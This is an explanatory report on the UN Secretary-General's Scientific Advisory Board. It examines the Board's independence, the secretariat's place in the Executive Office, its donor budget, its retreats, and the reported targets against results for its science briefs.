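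The institutions are more useful for finding the right few dozen people. In late 2024 the International Science Council asked its contacts to nominate experts and send in research on five topics. SCOR's *ISC Call For Experts & Resources* lists these as the deep sea, solar radiation modification (reflecting sunlight to cool the planet), ageing, decarbonisation and the verification of AI. The Board published briefs on all five in 2025. According to NF-POGO Alumni's *Call for experts and resources* (2024), the Board might also list the submitted research on its website as further reading. The Board thus found some of its helpers through an open call, but Guterres does not appear to have chosen its members that way.

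The network also reviews drafts and puts UN staff in individual countries in touch with researchers. The United Nations counted 26 such connections in 2025, against a target of 24, but did not describe what came of them. It also admitted that the Board had struggled to bring together "inclusive and diverse expert groups" for its early roundtables, although finding such people was much of the reason for having a network. The secretariat responded by involving more of the network's experts and by working with the Wellcome Trust and McMaster University to draw on research from developing countries.

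### How independent the Board is

The UN promises "independent insights" from a Board on which half the founding members held UN posts. The Board is fairly independent of governments, which neither nominate its members nor approve its advice, but much less independent of the UN. It seems to accept this distinction, since a diagram in its overview labels the external members "independent scientists" and the others "UN System entities".

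Everyone on the Board must serve in a personal capacity, but the UN members would lose their seats if they changed jobs. Their employers have not always treated the seats as personal. WMO announced that Luterbacher "is representing" the organisation, and its head looked forward to contributing WMO's expertise. Tshilidzi Marwala, the rector of the United Nations University, spoke in 2023 of his university's "distinct position" to advise the Secretary-General through the Board. His staff also help draft the Board's briefs.

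Some of the UN members are closer to Guterres than others. The technology envoy, Amandeep Gill, works directly for him. The chief scientist of the World Health Organization answers to the head of that agency, and could probably disagree with Guterres more easily than with the agency. The external members are the freest to speak because they don't depend on the UN for a salary or a career. But Guterres chose them, and they have no fixed term, so they have no guarantee of staying if a Secretary-General tires of their advice.

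There is a good case for mixing the two groups. UNDP argues that the structure gives the UN quick access to leading scientists, while the chief scientists lend legitimacy and "bridge the gap between research and policy". An ecologist in Córdoba is unlikely to know which UN office already works on a problem or what it could do with a new finding. A chief scientist should know both and can take the advice back to their agency. Anandkumar told Caltech that the UN already has excellent scientists but also wants outside views, especially on AI.

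There is limited evidence so far that the UN members provide this link to their agencies. One aim for 2025 was to coordinate scientific advice across the UN through four meetings of its chief scientists, but the UN appears to have held only one, "subject to availability". The chief scientists may well talk to each other in other ways, but having busy officials on the Board does not guarantee it a working connection to their agencies.

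The argument against mixing UN officials with external members is that the officials may find it hard to criticise their own employers. If the Secretary-General asked whether the UN had responded too slowly to a new pathogen, the World Health Organization's chief scientist would know the most about the answer but would also have the most reason to defend the agency. Guterres could have appointed only external members and invited the chief scientists to meetings, which would have preserved most of their knowledge without making them joint authors of the advice. The conflict matters less for a brief on quantum computing, where no agency on the Board has much of a record to defend. The two recent appointments also appear to have given the external members a majority, though the terms of reference do not provide for votes on advice.

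Bengio has co-chaired the AI Panel since March 2026. This does not make him a UN official, because the Panel's members also serve in a personal capacity, but he would be reviewing his own work if the Secretary-General asked the Board for a second opinion on the Panel's findings. He could declare the conflict and leave the answer to Li and Anandkumar. The advice might then be rather different, since Anandkumar complained to Caltech of "fearmongering" about AI.

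## The secretariat, its place in the Executive Office, and the Board's meetings

The UN's *Science and Diplomacy Joint Programme* (2025), the project document for the donor-funded programme that pays for the present Board, attributes the first Board's weakness mainly to its distance from UN decision-makers. Its secretariat worked in Paris, "disconnected from day-to-day decision-making processes" in New York. It could advise UN leaders only through an annual report and a yearly retreat with the Secretary-General. The first Board also had no wider network, which limited it to the fields of its 26 members.

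Those members would probably have agreed that distance was a problem, since in 2016 they asked Ban for a focal point in his own office. But the officials who blamed distance were also arguing for a replacement, and they understated how active the first Board was. It met five times in under two and a half years. Distance also cannot explain everything, because a Secretary-General can ignore nearby advisers as easily as advisers in Paris.

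### Inside the Executive Office

The UN's main remedy was to put the new secretariat in the Executive Office, within "the team that supports senior-level decision-making". That team is apparently the Strategic Planning and Monitoring Unit, whose director, Ayaka Suzuki, signed the project document for the Executive Office. Staff there should know which decisions are coming up, so they can offer a brief before senior officials decide.

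The Board's most important regular audience is the Senior Management Group. Under the rules Guterres issued in the UN's *Senior Management Group* (2018), he chairs the group, which normally meets every month. He listed 45 other members, including his deputy, the heads of UN departments, and the heads of UNICEF and the World Food Programme. The Executive Office, where the Board's staff work, convenes the meetings, writes the summaries and draws up the agendas, so it can give the Board a slot.

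The group is mainly a forum where the heads of UN bodies exchange information, so a briefing can warn 45 officials in an hour without leading to any decision or change. The Secretary-General may also use the group to give guidance on issues that cut across departments.

The group also overlaps little with the Board. Five UN bodies have chief scientists on the Board, but only one of them, the UN Environment Programme, had its head in the group in 2018. The heads of the other four (the World Health Organization, UNESCO, the Food and Agriculture Organization and the World Meteorological Organization) were not members. This may be an advantage, because those agencies already have plenty of scientists, while the officials who run peacekeeping or humanitarian aid are less likely to hear about synthetic biology from their own staff.

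### Who does what

The Joint Programme, which has three partners, provides the money and sets the division of labour. The Executive Office and the UN University's Centre for Policy Research jointly staff the secretariat, according to the UN MPTF Office, which administers the donors' money.

- The Executive Office leads. It manages the programme, deals with the network institutions and the rest of the UN, and handles communications and events.
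- The Centre for Policy Research, based in New York, does the research and drafts the briefs.
- The UN Office for Project Services (UNOPS), which runs projects for other UN bodies, takes care of travel and other operations.

The UN planned a small team, subject to funding: a programme manager and at least one project officer for operations, and a research lead, a research officer and an administrator at the university. The division of labour seems loose in practice. In its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), United Nations University credits its own centre with organising the Board's 2025 retreat, a job the project document assigns to the Executive Office.

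The secretariat's small staff has four workstreams. Under "advice", they produce briefs and longer reports for senior decision-makers. "Scanning" covers the yearly horizon scan. "Coordination" means bringing together scientists from across the UN and finding gaps in their expertise. "Connection" means linking the network institutions with UN staff in individual countries and publishing material for everyone else.

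A steering committee of UN officials oversees the programme. The Executive Office has three of the seven seats, including the chair, and the other two partners have two each. The committee approves the yearly work plan, divides the money and measures the Board's performance. It must meet at least once a year. It reserves no seats for Board members, so they have no formal vote on the budget for their work.

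### How a brief reaches its readers

The brief on deep-sea mining illustrates how the system works. In the third quarter of 2024, the secretariat was due to draw up a list of topics with Board members and network institutions and check it with UN leaders. By the end of the year, the Board had held a roundtable with deep-sea mining specialists, and the International Science Council had asked its contacts for experts and research on the deep sea.

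Under the UN's procedure, staff at the Centre for Policy Research then review the evidence and write a draft. The Board says research units in Brazil, Colombia and Uganda have prepared evidence syntheses (structured summaries of existing studies) for several of its briefs. Board members, chief scientists and network institutions comment on the draft. The Executive Office carries out a "risk review", and the steering committee approves the text.

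The Board published the brief on 19 May 2025, warning that seabed mining could do irreversible damage to marine ecosystems. The secretariat also sends briefs to resident coordinators, the UN's most senior development officials in individual countries. This one might be especially useful to a coordinator in a Pacific island state that is considering seabed mining.

The scientists on the Board thus help choose the subject and comment on the text, but other people do most of the writing. Sometimes the Board also gets help from outside the UN. It produced its June 2026 brief on tipping points in the Earth's climate with a German research centre, as described in the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *New UN brief highlights governance challenge of Earth system tipping points* (2026). Dividing the work this way is a sensible use of unpaid members' time and fairly common in scientific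 advice.

The approval step is harder to reconcile with the Board's independence. The UN introduced it to prevent "reputational harm" from inaccurate or highly contested claims. It also lets a committee of officials stop a brief that is accurate but awkward for the UN. There is no sign that the committee has done this, and the deep-sea brief is not especially cautious. The Board describes its briefs as independent assessments, so it matters to readers that UN managers have to clear them.

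The process is also slow, with at least four and a half months passing between the roundtable and publication. The UN set a target of four days on average for briefs that senior leaders request. That would leave no time for most of these steps, so such a brief would have to be a different product, probably a short private note. The UN has not reported how long such requests take, or whether it has received any.

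### The budget and the donors

The UN budgeted $2.14 million for the period from 15 June 2024 to 31 December 2027, or about $600,000 a year.

| Partner | Budget | Share of total | Staff costs included |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN University | $1,270,000 | 59% | $764,000 |
| UNOPS | $814,270 | 38% | $496,000 |
| Executive Office | $55,730 | 3% | None |

The office that leads the programme gets the smallest share of the money, which covers contractors, supplies, running costs and overheads but not staff. Another $250,000 of the $2.14 million total is for travel by staff and Board members. It is unclear who pays the programme manager. If the Executive Office does from its own budget, the total understates what the Board costs the UN. If UNOPS does, donors fund the person who runs the Board's daily work.

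The programme has two donors, the Turin foundation Fondazione Compagnia di San Paolo and the Quebec Research Fund, which finances research for the Canadian province. The UN's *Science and Diplomacy Joint Programme Annual Programme Narrative Progress Report* for 2024 lists contributions of $500,000 from the foundation and $100,000 from the fund. But the partners received only $87,663 of this that year, all of which went to the UN University. The first transfer came on 18 December, six months after the programme was due to start. The secretariat blamed a lack of funds for its failure to send briefs to resident coordinators in 2024.

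In its report for 2025, the UN lists contributions of $1 million and $200,000, and transfers of $1,091,291. The figures are probably running totals, since each contribution is exactly double the earlier one. If so, donors had covered 56% of the budget by the end of 2025, and the UN still had to find $940,000 for the last two years. If the figures are for 2025 alone, the gap was only $340,000. The money was finally reaching the partners, and most of it may have gone to the UN University, which received $983,268 through the same trust fund office in 2025, though some of that could be for other programmes.

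Relying on two donors is risky. The UN rated a failure to raise enough money as "possible", with a "major" impact. Donors can also observe the steering committee if they make this a condition of funding. In 2025 the secretariat met "the private sector partner", presumably the foundation, partly to "align upcoming priorities". The members and the Secretary-General are supposed to set the Board's priorities, so it would be useful to know what this alignment involved. It may have been ordinary grant management, and nothing suggests that a donor has picked a topic.

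The programme is due to end a year after Guterres's term does. His successor will inherit a secretariat that has a budget for 2027 but may not have the money to cover it.

### Retreats and other meetings

The UN's *Terms of Reference* state that all members of the Board should meet in person at least once a year. The Board has held two retreats under this rule, both at UN headquarters in New York. Members may also meet the Secretary-General and his senior managers online or in person as needed.

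The Board held its first retreat, a one-day meeting, on 12 September 2024, 13 months after its founding. According to the Board's *Annual Retreat of the Scientific Advisory Board*, the members discussed climate science, biotechnology and digital technology with Guterres and met his deputy, Amina Mohammed. IAP, the network of science academies, reported that trust in science was a major topic of the conversation with Guterres.

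The Board had almost certainly started work before then. Harvey wrote in *The SSRC Joins the UN's Scientific Advisory Network* (April 2024) that the UN had asked her organisation, the Social Science Research Council, for ideas on the Board's three initial priorities. She offered research on jobs, vaccination and the economic effects of public science funding.

The Board may also have held an early meeting online. UNTalent's *Individual Contractor for the SG's Scientific Advisory Board*, an undated copy of a UN job notice, refers to a "first Board meeting" at which Guterres set out his vision. The contractor would work part-time from home for three months, with tasks that included helping to set up a permanent secretariat and raise money for it. These details suggest that the meeting took place before the Joint Programme was running, though the notice could have gone out before the meeting.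 They also suggest that the Board had little support at the start.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports that at the second retreat, on 11 and 12 September 2025, members and network representatives agreed a public statement on open science, looked for new brief topics and discussed how to make better use of science across the UN. With Mohammed, they considered how scientific advice could help UN staff in individual countries with food, energy, climate and internet access. Singapore and South Africa hosted a panel on misinformation, which gave the Board some contact with diplomats. The Global Young Academy's *UN Secretary General Scientific Advisory Board Statement on Open Science* (2025) names Yensi Flores Bueso, the academy's co-chair, as its representative.

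There is no public sign of a retreat in 2026. As of June, the Chinese version of the Board's events page (*活动*) listed only the two earlier retreats, and the Board does not seem to have announced another since. Unless it has met privately or meets before the end of December, it will have missed its own minimum in Guterres's last year.

It is also unclear whether every member attended the retreats, as the rule requires. In both annual reports, the UN listed bringing the members together regularly as one of its main difficulties. The secretariat gave plenty of notice of the 2024 retreat so that as many people as possible could attend. In 2025 it added an "Update Call" for members and network institutions.

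The Board's fixed calendar is thus similar to the one that the UN criticised in the first Board. It has a yearly retreat with the Secretary-General and a yearly report, now in the form of a horizon scan. Any improvement has to come from what the Board does between the two, and there has been some. In April 2025 the secretariat presented the horizon scan to the Senior Management Group, a couple of months later than planned. Guterres also received a separate briefing that year on how to govern neurotechnology and synthetic biology. Yoshua Bengio briefed him in 2026, although Bengio was by then also co-chairing the AI Panel. A secretariat in Paris might have struggled to arrange these contacts, but they are still few.

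Meetings of the UN's chief scientists have been harder to organise. In its 2024 report, the UN said quarterly calls had begun, which would mean about two in the half-year the report covered. In its 2025 report, the UN again mentioned quarterly meetings in one column of its results table, but elsewhere referred only to "a meeting". It also gave the starting figure as zero, as if the 2024 calls had not happened.

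### Targets and results

The annual reports give a target for most activities, though not always a result.

| Activity | 2024 target | 2024 result | 2025 target | 2025 result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short science briefs | 4 | 2 | 6 | 9 |
| Briefs sent to resident coordinators | 6 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Links between network institutions and UN country staff | 12 | None reported | 24 | 26 |
| Briefings for French-speaking country staff | 2 | None reported | 2 | 2 |
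| Meetings of chief scientists | 4 | No figure | 4 | Apparently 1 |

The programme clearly did much more in 2025, once the money had arrived. The UN names only seven of the nine briefs in the text of its 2025 report. The other two are almost certainly those on neurotechnology and synthetic biology, which it had already counted in 2024. The Board's website dates both to 14 January 2025, so they could be counted in either year, but not in both. Leaving them in the 2024 count gives seven new briefs for 2025, still one more than planned.

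The UN had also lowered its target. In the project document of January 2025, it aimed for 12 short briefs and four long research reports a year. By the time it reported on 2025, the target was six briefs, with no number for long reports. The programme fell well short of the original plan. The lower target was probably more realistic for a team of about five, and one good brief is more useful than two rushed ones. But the UN did not explain the change, and someone who read only the annual report would see that the programme had beaten its target by half, without learning that the target had been lowered.

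The UN planned a yearly assessment of gaps in its scientific expertise, but neither annual report records a finished one. An online platform to connect researchers with UN country staff was postponed to 2026. In one part of the 2025 report, the UN says that all nine briefs exist in all six official languages, but in another it says that translation has begun and mentions only two. The scan published in January 2026 drew on 192 experts, compared with the 20 planned.

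All these figures come from the programme itself. A programme officer in the Executive Office submitted both annual reports, and the steering committee that judges performance consists of the three organisations that receive the money. No mid-term evaluation had taken place by the end of 2025. This is normal for a small UN project, and the reports disclose missed meetings and funding problems fairly openly. But they mostly count outputs, and distributing a brief to every resident coordinator doesn't show that it influenced any decisions.

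The UN planned to measure the Board's influence by counting the decisions by its senior committees, including the Senior Management Group, that reflected options informed by the Board's advice. Its target was five a year, and it intended to use the system that already tracks those committees' decisions. Officials might have made the same choices anyway, but this measure is much closer to the Board's purpose than a count of briefs. Neither annual report gives a figure or names a decision that the Board's advice changed, so the UN may have found none or may never have counted.
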